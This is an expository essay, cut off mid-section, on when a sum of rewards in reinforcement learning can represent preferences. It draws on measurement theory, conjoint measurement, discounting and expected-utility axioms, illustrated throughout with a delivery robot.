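# When a sum of rewards represents what people want

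## Rewards, preferences and scales

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. Each event has a numerical score, called a reward, and training changes the system's behaviour to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and to train language models. In most of these cases, somebody chose the rewards to get something done and intended the sum to represent what they wanted. Whether it does is a question about preferences and measurement more than about learning, and economists, psychologists and mathematicians had worked out much of the answer before reinforcement learning was a field.

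### A robot's day as a sum

Suppose that at each step of its day, a company's delivery robot does one of three things: it delivers a parcel, idles or injures a person. A whole sequence of steps, such as *delivered, idle, delivered*, is a trajectory (called a "history" in some papers). The company's engineers attach a reward to each event, say +1 for a delivery, 0 for an idle step and −100 for an injury. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, so *delivered, idle, delivered* has a return of 2. These are Markov rewards, which means that each depends only on the current step, so the tenth parcel of the day has the same reward as the first.

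Engineers often give later rewards less weight. They pick a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply everything after a step by it before adding:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = r_1 + \gamma\,(r_2 + \gamma r_3 + \dots)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the trajectory *delivered, idle, delivered* has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Part of the reason for discounting is technical. If a robot works forever and delivers a parcel at every step, the plain sum of its rewards grows without limit. So does the sum for a worse robot that delivers only at every other step. Discounting at 0.9 gives them returns of 10 and about 5.3. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain sum.

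The robot learns a policy, a possibly random rule for what to do in each situation. Streets are unpredictable, so a policy usually leads to a lottery, a set of trajectories each with a probability. Reinforcement learning ranks policies by expected return, the average of the trajectories' returns weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a robot has a two-step errand past a crowded crossing, with rewards of 1 for each delivery, 0 for standing idle and −100 for injuring somebody, and no discounting. A cautious robot waits and then delivers one parcel, for a return of 1. A hasty robot drives straight on. It delivers two parcels in 98 cases out of 100, and in the other two it injures somebody and then stands idle. Its expected return is 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.04, so the cautious policy is better. If the engineers had set the injury reward at −40, the hasty policy would have an expected return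 of 1.16 and would be better. The two policies tie at −48. An engineer who typed −100 may have meant only "very bad", but the number determines whether the robot waits at the crossing.

### The reward hypothesis

This way of working rests on an assumption that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well ...". A scalar is a single number. Under this hypothesis, there should be a way to assign rewards for any goal so that pursuing the goal is the same as pursuing the largest expected sum of rewards.

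*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) considers the reward hypothesis alongside a definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI, because it would cover every goal. If the hypothesis is false, that conclusion doesn't follow, and for some goals there are no right rewards for an engineer to find.

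An engineer can always write down *some* rewards, and the robot will maximise them whether or not they fit what the company wants. Bowling and colleagues proved that, given their reading of the hypothesis, Markov rewards can represent a set of preferences exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward therefore forces the goal to meet all five, whether or not they suit it. The paper's main example is completeness, the condition that for any two things, either one is better or they are equally good. Somebody may find a walk on the beach and a breakfast impossible to compare, which is not the same as finding them equally good. Rewards can't represent this difference, since of two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. The delivery company may likewise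 have no view on how many parcels matter as much as an injury, but its engineers adopted one when they wrote −100.

Abel and colleagues ask designers to know what they give up when they write a reward, and to stay open to other ways of stating a goal. They do not conclude that designers should stop using rewards.

In the robot's case, the company has the preferences and the robot does the maximising. Bowling and colleagues treat an agent that pursues its own wants separately, and extend their result to the robot's case.

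### Numbers that stand for preferences

A reward of −100 has no meaning by itself, so the number alone can't be right or wrong. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that rewards, whether a single 7 or the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4, have meaning only through the preferences they refer to. They compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language, and preferences to what its sentences are about. Two sets of rewards that yield the same preferences therefore mean the same thing, as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" do.

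A preference relation is a record of which of two things is at least as good as the other, with no numbers attached. The general account of how numbers come to be attached to such a record belongs to measurement theory. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, begin with a collection of things and the relations among them, for instance all living people and the relation "born before". They then look for numbers whose relations have the same structure. Dates of birth will do, because one person was born before another exactly when the date is smaller. For the robot, the task is to give every trajectory $A$ a number $u(A)$ such that

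$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(A) \ge u(B)$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". On the left stands a relation among trajectories and on the right a relation among numbers. Two trajectories may share a number if the company is indifferent between them.

Anyone who can rank a finite list of trajectories from worst to best, ties included, can number them by their place in the ranking. The reward hypothesis requires more, because the number for a trajectory must also be the sum of numbers for its steps. An assignment of numbers to steps that achieves this is called an additive representation, and one may not exist. Suppose the company prefers *delivered, idle* to *idle, delivered* because customers like their parcels early. No pair of rewards for the two events makes the plain sum match this preference, because both trajectories add up the same two numbers. A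 discount factor helps in this case. If *delivered* earns 1, *idle* earns 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the returns are 1 and 0.9, which matches the company's preference.

Suppes and Zinnes caution that some numerical structure will match any finite collection of things if the relations among the numbers can be odd enough. A representation is therefore useful only when the numerical relations are simple and familiar. In reinforcement learning, these relations are "greater than" and addition. They are chosen in advance, and a given set of preferences may or may not fit them.

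### Scale types

The same thing can usually be represented equally well by different sets of numbers, as a length can be given in feet or in metres. A change from one set of numbers to another that represents the thing equally well is called an admissible transformation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its members disagreed mainly about what "measurement" meant. In response, the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) to recognise several types of measurement and to classify them by their admissible transformations.

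The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is **ordinal**. Mineralogists observe which minerals scratch which others and number them from 1 to 10 in that order. Only the order carries information, so any strictly increasing function of the numbers is admissible, and 1, 2, 3 could be replaced with 1, 50, 51.

Temperature in degrees Celsius is an **interval** scale. Its admissible transformations have the form $\varphi(x) = ax + b$ with $a > 0$, where $a$ changes the size of the degree and $b$ moves the zero. The conversion to Fahrenheit, $\tfrac{9}{5}x + 32$, is one of them.

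Length is a **ratio** scale. We can choose the unit but not the zero, so the only allowed transformations are $\varphi(x) = ax$ with $a > 0$.

Any transformation admissible for length is also admissible for temperature, and any transformation admissible for temperature is also admissible for Mohs hardness. The classification is still in use. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, classifies the ranking of models on a leaderboard as ordinal and a hypothetical capability score with an arbitrary zero as interval.

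A property can have different scale types depending on how it is measured. Hardness is ordinal when the evidence is a scratch test, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, other methods, such as those of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop, allow ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes argue more generally that the numbers alone don't determine the scale type. We also need to know which relations among the things measured are being represented, and which relations among numbers represent them. The scale type for preferences likewise depends on whether people have compared only trajectories that are certain to happen or lotteries as well.

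Researchers disagree about whether Stevens's list of scale types is complete. Luce and Narens (1987), in *Measurement Scales on the Continuum*, found essentially only one further type, between ratio and interval, for continuous quantities whose objects have no distinguishing properties. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that many scales used in actual research fall between ordinal and interval. Rizza (2025) objects that recent criticism of this sort has separated measurement theory from the scientific work that gives it its purpose.

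### Meaningful statements

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true or false. Larroulet Philippi uses the example of one place at 20 °C and another at 10 °C. The first number is twice the second, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Neither scale describes the weather better than the other, so the statement that the first place is "twice as hot" is not meaningful.

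Comparisons of differences pass it. The step from 10 to 20 °C is twice the step from 10 to 15 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 18 and 9 degrees. This holds for every interval scale, because $b$ cancels within each difference and $a$ cancels between them:

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(ay+b)}{(az+b)-(aw+b)} = \frac{x-y}{z-w}$$

An ordinal scale gives only the order, so comparing differences or averages on it is not meaningful. Larroulet Philippi considers two groups of minerals with Mohs numbers 2, 3, 4 and 3, 3, 3, which have the same average. Replacing every number $x$ by $2^x$ preserves the order but turns the groups into 4, 8, 16 and 8, 8, 8, so the first group now has the higher average, 9.3 against 8. The medians are still equal, and Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, recommend comparing medians when only the order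 is known.

"Meaningful" is a technical term here, and a slightly misleading one. A meaningful statement can be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a man who says he weighs a thousand times what he weighed a year ago, which is false in both kilograms and pounds. Statements that are meaningless in this sense can still be understood and checked. Anyone can verify that one Celsius reading is double another, but the result depends partly on where the Celsius scale has its zero.

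### Three questions in one

Whether a sum of rewards represents what the company wants from its robot depends partly on whether the company's preferences have an additive representation. Utility theory gives conditions under which one exists, and these differ depending on whether the preferences are over trajectories that are certain to occur or over lotteries.

If a representation exists, it may not be unique, even with a delivery fixed at +1 and an idle step at 0. At the crossing, setting an injury at either −100 or −40 ranks *delivered, delivered* above *idle, delivered* and puts *injured, idle* last. Knowing only that ranking gives no reason to choose one number over the other, although they lead to opposite policies.

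Whether a conclusion drawn from the rewards is meaningful depends on what fixes their values. If only the ranking of those three trajectories does, the claim that the cautious policy has the higher expected return is not meaningful. The claim that an injury is a hundred times as bad as a delivery is good requires a fixed zero, and whether rewards have one depends on their scale type.

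## Adding up steps when outcomes are certain

Suppose that the delivery company knows exactly how each possible day would go, so that it compares whole trajectories and never has to gamble on them. If every trajectory has $n$ steps, we can write one as a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. An additive representation then gives each step its own function, $v_1, \dots, v_n$, such that

$$x \succsim y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad v_1(x_1) + \dots + v_n(x_n) \ge v_1(y_1) + \dots + v_n(y_n)$$

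This is more flexible than the usual setup in reinforcement learning. A parcel may be worth 5 in the first hour, 1 in the second and 3 in the third. A Markov reward with a discount factor uses the same function at every step and discounts it at a fixed rate.

Lengths can be added because laying two rods end to end makes a rod as long as both together. According to *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986), the physicist N. R. Campbell held that all fundamental measurement rests on an operation of this kind. Campbell, who sat on the British Association committee whose dispute Stevens was answering, thought psychology had no such operation.

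Preferences are sometimes about things that can be combined, but the value of the combination may not add up the way the lengths of rods do. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, describe someone who prefers three pairs of trousers alone to three jackets alone, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If clothes added up like rods, adding three pairs of trousers to both sides of the first comparison would preserve it, and this person would prefer the six pairs. The difficulty goes away if trousers and jackets are valued separately and the two values are added. For example, if three pairs of trousers are worth 5, six pairs 6 and three jackets 4, then three pairs of trousers beat three jackets by 5 to 4, and three of each beats six pairs of trousers by 9 to 6.

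Conjoint measurement is the theory of when such separate values exist and how to find them. Debreu developed it for economists in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed it independently in 1964, using weaker, purely algebraic assumptions. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky wrote the textbook account in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

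### Measuring one step against another

The theory measures value using trade-offs instead of rods. In this example, the robot's day has two steps, a morning and an afternoon, and the company judges each by the percentage of parcels that arrive on time. The starting point is 50% in both, and the unit of value is the improvement from 50% to 60% in the morning.

The company now has to say what afternoon level would make up for losing that improvement. Suppose the answer is 58%, so that (60, 50) and (50, 58) are equally good. If an additive representation exists, going from 50% to 58% in the afternoon is worth one unit. If (60, 58) is also as good as (50, 68), then going from 50% to 68% is worth two units. The levels 50%, 58%, 68% and so on form a standard sequence, in which every step has the same value even though the first two steps are 8 and 10 percentage points.

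The company can now use one afternoon unit to mark off mornings in the same way. If $m$ is the morning worth two units, then $(m, 50)$ is as good as $(60, 58)$. The marks form a grid of days, and all days with the same total should be equally good. The construction guarantees this for totals of one and two units. A total of three is the first real test, because $(m, 58)$ and $(60, 68)$ should be equally good but the construction doesn't guarantee that they are.

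### The conditions

An additive representation requires a complete and transitive ranking. Completeness means that the company can compare every pair of outcomes, and Abel and colleagues' objection to it applies whether or not outcomes are certain. Transitivity rules out circles, in which $A$ is better than $B$, $B$ than $C$ and $C$ than $A$. Ties are more awkward. The company may not care whether a parcel comes at 10:00 or 10:01, or about any other single minute, but still care about an hour. If it were indifferent to each of the sixty minutes, transitivity would make it indifferent to the hour as well. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that the same problem arises with rods whose lengths differ by less than the eye can see, and they treat transitivity as an idealisation in which comparisons are perfect.

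Step independence means that the steps two trajectories have in common don't affect which trajectory is preferred. If *delivered, idle, delivered* is better than *idle, idle, delivered*, the first must stay better when an injury replaces the last delivery in both. The condition also covers groups of steps, so the rate at which the company trades the morning against the afternoon can't depend on the evening. This rules out a taste for variety. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a person who prefers pizza to steak may still want steak tomorrow after pizza today, and pizza tomorrow after steak today. The condition also rules out items that are worth more together, as when a robot delivers furniture and a mattress is worth more to a customer who already has the bed frame.

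Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame such failures on a poor choice of components and say that variety, if it matters, should be a component of its own. For the robot, this means adding information to the description of a step, such as what the customer has already received. This repair is often sensible, but if each step's description contains the whole day so far, the value of the last step can reproduce any ranking, so step independence no longer rules out any ranking.

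A two-step day needs a further condition, double cancellation. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be possible mornings and $x$, $y$ and $z$ possible afternoons. Then

$$\text{if } (a,z) \succsim (c,y) \text{ and } (c,x) \succsim (b,z), \text{ then } (a,x) \succsim (b,y)$$

To see why a sum requires this, write each preference as an inequality and add the two:

$$v_1(a) + v_2(z) + v_1(c) + v_2(x) \ge v_1(c) + v_2(y) + v_1(b) + v_2(z)$$

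The values of $c$ and $z$ appear on both sides and cancel. The version with ties in place of $\succsim$ is the Thomsen condition, which makes $(m, 58)$ and $(60, 68)$ tie on the grid. Luce and Suppes (2002), in *Representational Measurement Theory*, explain geometrically why step independence isn't enough. If we plot the ranking against one step, with a separate curve for each level of the other, step independence means that the curves never cross. For the steps to add up, we must also be able to turn the curves into parallel straight lines by stretching the axes, and not every set of curves that never cross allows this.

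The problem with double cancellation is that hardly anyone has an opinion about it, whereas people can say whether they care about variety. Double cancellation mostly restates the arithmetic of addition as a rule for preferences, and it is hard to say what would be wrong with somebody who broke it.

Solvability requires steps to vary finely enough to allow exact ties. Suppose a morning followed by one afternoon is better than a given day, and the same morning followed by another afternoon is worse. Then there must be a third afternoon that, after the same morning, ties exactly with the given day. We need such ties to build a standard sequence. The condition excludes a robot whose steps can only be *delivered*, *idle* or *injured*, because there are no steps between these three.

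Early versions of the theory made the stronger assumption that, whatever one component is, some level of the other can always produce a tie. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate the difference with a firm that can invest in software or in cocaine. The stronger assumption implies that some profit would make the cocaine project exactly as good as the software project, while the weaker one allows the firm to refuse the cocaine project at any profit.

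Narens and Luce distinguish conditions that hold whenever a sum exists from structural conditions, which only limit the cases a theorem covers. Solvability is structural, so its failure doesn't show that the company's preferences lack a sum. Wakker (1988) argues in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* that observations can be compatible with each condition separately but contradict them together, so it's unclear how much one assumes about people's actual preferences by accepting solvability. Debreu's continuity assumption has the same problem, and Wakker considers it worse there.

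The Archimedean condition requires every standard sequence that stays between two fixed levels to be finite. It rules out an afternoon so good that no number of equal improvements could match it. People who hold that some harms outweigh any amount of convenience object to this condition. But a sum can still represent their preferences when trajectories are short and few events are possible. In a ten-step day, a reward of −100 for an injury outweighs everything that nine deliveries could add.

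Bouyssou and Pirlot state the resulting theorem for two-step trajectories. If solvability holds and both steps affect the ranking, an additive representation exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies step independence, the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean condition. The values are unique apart from the choice of a common unit and of a zero for each step.

### Nine days without a sum

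A small example shows how a reasonable-looking ranking can fail. The company now grades each half of the day as poor, fair or good, and ranks the nine possible days from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Poor afternoon | Fair afternoon | Good afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor morning** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Fair morning** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Good morning** | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so a better grade for one half of the day always raises the rank, whatever the other half is like. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies step independence.

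Write $p$, $f$ and $g$ for the values of a poor, fair and good morning, and $P$, $F$ and $G$ for those of the afternoons. The order 6 > 5 > 4 requires

$$g + P > f + F \quad\text{and}\quad f + F > p + G$$

and therefore $g + P > p + G$. The order 3 > 2 and the order 8 > 7 require

$$p + F > f + P \quad\text{and}\quad f + G > g + F$$

Adding these two inequalities and cancelling $f$ and $F$ gives $p + G > g + P$, the exact opposite. So no values for the six half-days give sums in this order.

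Bouyssou and Pirlot, who give this ranking in abstract form, note that it satisfies the Thomsen condition trivially because it has no ties. The failure shows up as a violation of the version of double cancellation with $\succsim$, because *poor, fair* ranks above *fair, poor* and *fair, good* ranks above *good, fair*, but *poor, good* ranks below *good, poor*.

A manager could plausibly have these preferences. Someone who likes a day to improve will rank *poor, fair* above *fair, poor*, and *fair, good* above *good, fair*. The same manager may see a jump from poor to good as a sign that someone neglected the morning, and rate the day lower for it. This judgment depends on how the two halves fit together, so separate values for each half can't represent it.

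### Why a third step helps

With three or more steps, the theorem no longer needs to assume the Thomsen condition. Bouyssou and Pirlot call this a surprise, and trace it to step independence being a stronger condition for three steps than for two. With three steps, it also requires the company's trade-offs between any two steps to stay the same whatever happens at the third, whereas with two steps only a single step can be held fixed.

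The derivation is short. Add an evening $w$ to each day, and suppose that $(a,z,w) \sim (c,y,w)$ and $(c,x,w) \sim (b,z,w)$, where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". Use solvability to find an evening $w'$ that makes up for having afternoon $z$ in place of $y$, so that $(c,z,w') \sim (c,y,w)$. Then $(a,z,w) \sim (c,z,w')$ as well, because both are as good as $(c,y,w)$. These ties give a chain:

$$(a,x,w) \sim (c,x,w') \sim (b,z,w') \sim (b,y,w)$$

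The first link is the tie between $(a,z,w)$ and $(c,z,w')$ with $x$ in place of the shared afternoon $z$. The second is the tie between $(c,x,w)$ and $(b,z,w)$ with $w'$ in place of the shared evening. The third is the tie that defined $w'$, with $b$ in place of the shared morning. Each replacement is an application of step independence, and the two ends of the chain are what the Thomsen condition requires. (A full proof also has to deal with cases where no suitable $w'$ is in range.)

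This answers part of the complaint against double cancellation. On long trajectories with finely graded steps, nobody has to defend it separately, because a ranking that violates it must also violate one of the other conditions. But the fine grading is necessary. Gonzales (1996), in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, showed that at least three components must be solvable for step independence alone to guarantee an additive utility. Two are enough if the Thomsen condition is also assumed, but one is not enough.

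### When there are only finitely many trajectories

Most reward functions that engineers write by hand cover a short list of events, so solvability fails and the derivation above doesn't apply. Longer trajectories don't fix this. The classic example comes from probability theory, where Bruno de Finetti had asked whether a sensible ranking of events by likelihood always agrees with some assignment of probabilities. An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the states it contains, so each state is like a step with two grades, in the event or out of it. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a sensible ranking over five states that agrees with no assignment of probabilities.

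The same thing can happen to a robot with a five-step route that either delivers or idles at each step. Start by valuing deliveries at steps 1 to 5 at 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and idling at 0. Leaving aside the steps that two trajectories share, exactly four pairs tie. A delivery at step 4 alone, for instance, equals deliveries at steps 1 and 3, since 6 = 1 + 5. Let the company break the four ties as follows, and break them the same way whatever happens at the shared steps:

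| Better: deliveries at steps | Worse: deliveries at steps | Original total of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 11 |
| 2 and 5 | 1, 3 and 4 | 12 |

The new ranking is still complete and transitive, more deliveries are still better, and step independence still holds. The first two columns both contain two deliveries at each of steps 1, 3 and 4 and one at each of steps 2 and 5, so their totals are equal whatever the values are. But the four preferences together require the left column's total to be larger.

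Dana Scott turned this kind of bookkeeping into a general criterion in 1964. His test applies to any collection of pairs of trajectories in which, at every step, each event occurs as often on the left as on the right. A ranking fails if it places every left-hand trajectory at least as high as its partner and at least one strictly higher. A complete ranking of finitely many trajectories has an additive representation exactly when it passes this test for every number of pairs. The nine-day ranking fails at three pairs and the five-step ranking at four.

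According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, no finite part of the sequence is enough for every finite case, because for each number of pairs some ranking passes up to that number and fails at the next. For trajectories of a given size, a finite list is enough, but the shortest one is hard to find. *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement* (Ng, 2023) reports the shortest list for two components with five levels each, and describes the general question as a longstanding open problem.

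In practice, linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, can replace checking the conditions one by one. Each preference is a linear inequality in the unknown step values, and the program determines whether the inequalities have a solution. For the nine days there are six unknowns and eight inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking. Since multiplying all values by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, the program can use "greater by at least 1" in place of "greater than". Any solution is a set of step values that fits the ranking. If there is none, some of the inequalities add up to a contradiction, as the four above did, and these are the judgements to take back to the company. Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest asking the person to reconsider some of them, or settling for the values that violate the fewest.

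The method also works when the company has compared only some of its trajectories, as is usual. Three events and twenty steps give about 3.5 billion trajectories, which is too many to rank. A solution then shows that the comparisons made so far fit some sum, but further comparisons may still rule it out.

### From separate values to one reward and a discount factor

Even a successful test yields a separate value function for every step. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans found the condition that relates these functions to one another, which is stationarity. He considered programmes of consumption that go on forever, and assumed that if two programmes begin with the same step, dropping that step and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change which is preferred.

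Suppose that the robot's endless trajectories have an additive representation $v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots$, and put the same event in front of two of them. Everything in them now happens one step later, so the comparison depends on $v_2(x_1) + v_3(x_2) + \dots$ instead. Under stationarity, both sums must rank all trajectories alike. Since additive values are unique apart from a common unit and separate zeros, each function must be a rescaled copy of the one before it, with the same factor $\gamma$ every time:

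$$v_{t+1} = \gamma\, v_t + \text{constant}$$

If we drop the constants, which don't affect any comparison, and write $r$ for $v_1$, the total becomes $r(x_1) + \gamma\, r(x_2) + \gamma^2 r(x_3) + \dots$, which is the discounted return of a Markov reward. Koopmans also proved that stationarity, with continuity and a requirement that the present matters, implies impatience for broad classes of programmes. The need for finite totals already forces $\gamma$ below 1, so we don't have to assume that earlier is better.

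The original proof had a gap. Koopmans applied the conditions to all conceivable programmes, which forces utility to stay within bounds. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) explain in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* that he hadn't intended this. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and unbounded step values such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every discounted term is 1.8 times the last and the total is infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues restrict the theorem to programmes that are as good as some constant one and whose distant future eventually stops mattering to comparisons with constant programmes. They also show that independence is needed only for trade-offs between the first two steps, because stationarity extends it to the rest. A robot with three possible events has bounded rewards, so the gap doesn't affect it.

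Preferences can violate stationarity and still be represented by a sum. Suppose the robot starts at eight, each step takes an hour, and customers leave home at nine. The company prefers a parcel in the first hour to one in the second. If an idle hour is added before both, the parcels arrive in the second and third hours, when everybody has left and the company no longer cares which it is. A sum with separate values for each hour can represent these preferences. A sum with the same reward values for every hour and a constant discount factor can't, unless the description of a step includes the time of day. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard stationarity as the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model, and observed violations led economists to alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting.

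### Sums or products

There is an objection to all this talk of adding. If $v_1(x_1) + \dots + v_n(x_n)$ ranks the trajectories correctly, so does any increasing function of it, and one such function turns sums into products:

$$e^{v_1(x_1) + \dots + v_n(x_n)} = e^{v_1(x_1)} \times \dots \times e^{v_n(x_n)}$$

If we use 2 in place of $e$, the robot's rewards of 1 for a delivery and 0 for idling become multipliers of 2 and 1. Multiplying them gives the trajectory *delivered, idle, delivered* a score of 4 instead of 2, and every comparison between trajectories stays the same. Addition therefore seems to be only a notational convention, and it seems wrong to claim that the company "adds up" its parcels.

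The objection is right about the plus sign. Narens and Luce describe the additive and multiplicative forms as equivalent, and say that psychologists and economists prefer sums while physicists prefer products, as when mass is volume times density. Suppes and Zinnes note that even the measurement of mass allows different numerical interpretations. Classical physics adds velocities, for example, while relativity combines $u$ and $v$ as $(u+v)/(1+uv/c^2)$, where $c$ is the speed of light. A change of scale would turn this back into plain addition, but light would then have infinite velocity, and velocity would no longer be proportional to distance divided by time. Physicists keep the more complicated rule because the usual scale is more convenient elsewhere. The company can choose freely between sums and products only while outcomes are certain, because averaging products over a lottery can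 give a different ranking from averaging sums.

Whether a ranking has such a representation at all is not a matter of convention. Multiplying can't reproduce the ranking of the nine days, because the logarithms of the multipliers would then be values whose sums rank the days correctly, and no such values exist. Whether the company trades mornings against afternoons in the same way regardless of the evening, and whether its preferences satisfy double cancellation, are facts about the company that its engineers can't change by multiplying instead of adding.

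## Adding up steps when outcomes are uncertain

Sums and products stop being interchangeable once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the company cares only about how many of its next two days are good. One plan gives it an even chance of two good days or two bad days. Another guarantees one good day and one bad day, with an even chance of either order. If a good day counts as 1 and a bad day as 0, both plans have an expected sum of 1, so a company that maximises the expected sum is indifferent between them.

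Other scores rank the trajectories themselves in exactly the same way. Any score that rises with the number of good days, $k$, will do, such as the square root of $k$ or a product in which every good day doubles the total. Their averages come out differently:

| Score for $k$ good days | Two good or two bad days | One good and one bad day | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 1 | 1 | Neither |
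| $\sqrt{k}$ | 0.71 | 1 | One good, one bad |
| $2^k$ | 2.5 | 2 | Two good or two bad |

When outcomes are certain, the company's choices cannot reveal which of the three scores it has. Its ranking satisfies step independence, double cancellation and stationarity under each one. But the scores lead to three different decisions about the plans, so the fact that a sum ranks sure trajectories correctly is not enough to justify maximising its expected value.

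Each of the three decisions can be sensible. Every day has a 50% chance of being good under both plans, which differ only in how the days' outcomes are correlated. A company whose savings cover one bad day but not two should want the mixed days, while one that needs two good days to win a contract should want the all-or-nothing plan. Economists call a preference for the mixed days correlation aversion. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) defines it as a dislike of added positive correlation between periods, and *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) reports that people usually have it.

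### Four axioms for lotteries

To find which score to average, we need to know the company's preferences over lotteries. The standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, has four axioms. Below, $pA + (1-p)C$ is the lottery that leads to $A$ with probability $p$ and to $C$ otherwise, where $A$ and $C$ may themselves be lotteries.

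Completeness is a stronger requirement here than it was with sure trajectories. The company must be able to compare delivering five parcels with a 3% chance of an injury to delivering four with a 2% chance, and here too it may not be able to. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared, and point out that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. In Aumann's theory, a utility agrees with every preference the person has, but it also ranks pairs that the person can't compare. A robot still has to act in those cases, and its choice then follows the utility's ranking even though the company has no such preference.

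Transitivity rules out circular preferences among lotteries, as it did among trajectories. Critics of transitivity, and of the theory as a whole, usually object that people's choices don't fit. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many departures. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that no coherent goal can contain circular preferences. This is a good answer for a company that writes down its goal after thinking about it. It is weaker when engineers infer rewards from people's choices, because then the behaviour is the only evidence about the goal.

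The independence axiom holds that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is preferred:

$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C \qquad (0 < p < 1)$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. According to Fishburn and Wakker (1995), they assumed it implicitly by mixing whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries. Dalkey pointed this out in 1949, but few people noticed, and Malinvaud cleared the matter up in 1952.

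Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom with a coin-toss example. Suppose somebody has tossed a coin but not yet shown the result. If it landed heads, the company gets $C$ whatever it chooses, and if it landed tails, the company gets its choice of $A$ or $B$. The choice matters only on tails, so the company should choose whichever of $A$ and $B$ it prefers.

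A limit on risk conflicts with independence. Suppose the company wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the chance of an injury stays at or below 1%. At the crowded crossing, the hasty policy injures somebody in 2 cases out of 100, which is over the limit, so the company prefers the cautious policy. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the customer cancels the errand and the robot stays at home. The hasty policy's chance of an injury falls to 1%, which is within the limit, and it delivers 0.98 parcels on average, compared with 0.5 for the cautious policy. The company now prefers the hasty policy, and this reversal violates independence.

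Once the customer confirms, the chance of an injury is 2% again, and the company wants to switch back to the cautious policy. Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this kind violate sequential consistency, a weaker condition than independence. It requires that the better way to continue from some point stay the same once that point is certain to be reached. They think this condition is much harder to reject than independence. A company could still reject it, for instance because it has promised a regulator to keep the injury rate across all planned errands within a limit. It would then have to bind its robots in advance to policies that it will later want to change.

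Continuity, the fourth axiom, requires a break-even point. If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there must be some probability $p$ with

$$pA + (1-p)C \sim B$$

Someone who thinks no number of parcels is worth any chance of an injury will reject this axiom. Dropping it leads to goals with absolute priorities, which a single number can't represent. The standard reply is that hardly anyone acts on such priorities. For example, a company that sends a robot into the street to deliver parcels accepts some small chance of an injury.

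Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, give an example of a goal that refuses such risks. Every lottery with any chance of an unacceptable event ranks below every lottery without one, and the risky lotteries are ranked only by the size of that chance. This breaks continuity and also independence, because a day with two deliveries ranks above a day with one, but the two days tie once each carries the same 1% chance of an injury. They prove that such a goal still has optimal policies although no reward function expresses it, so a company that rejects the axioms may still have an optimal policy.

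### A utility for whole trajectories

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a utility $u$, a number for each trajectory, whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the preferences do:

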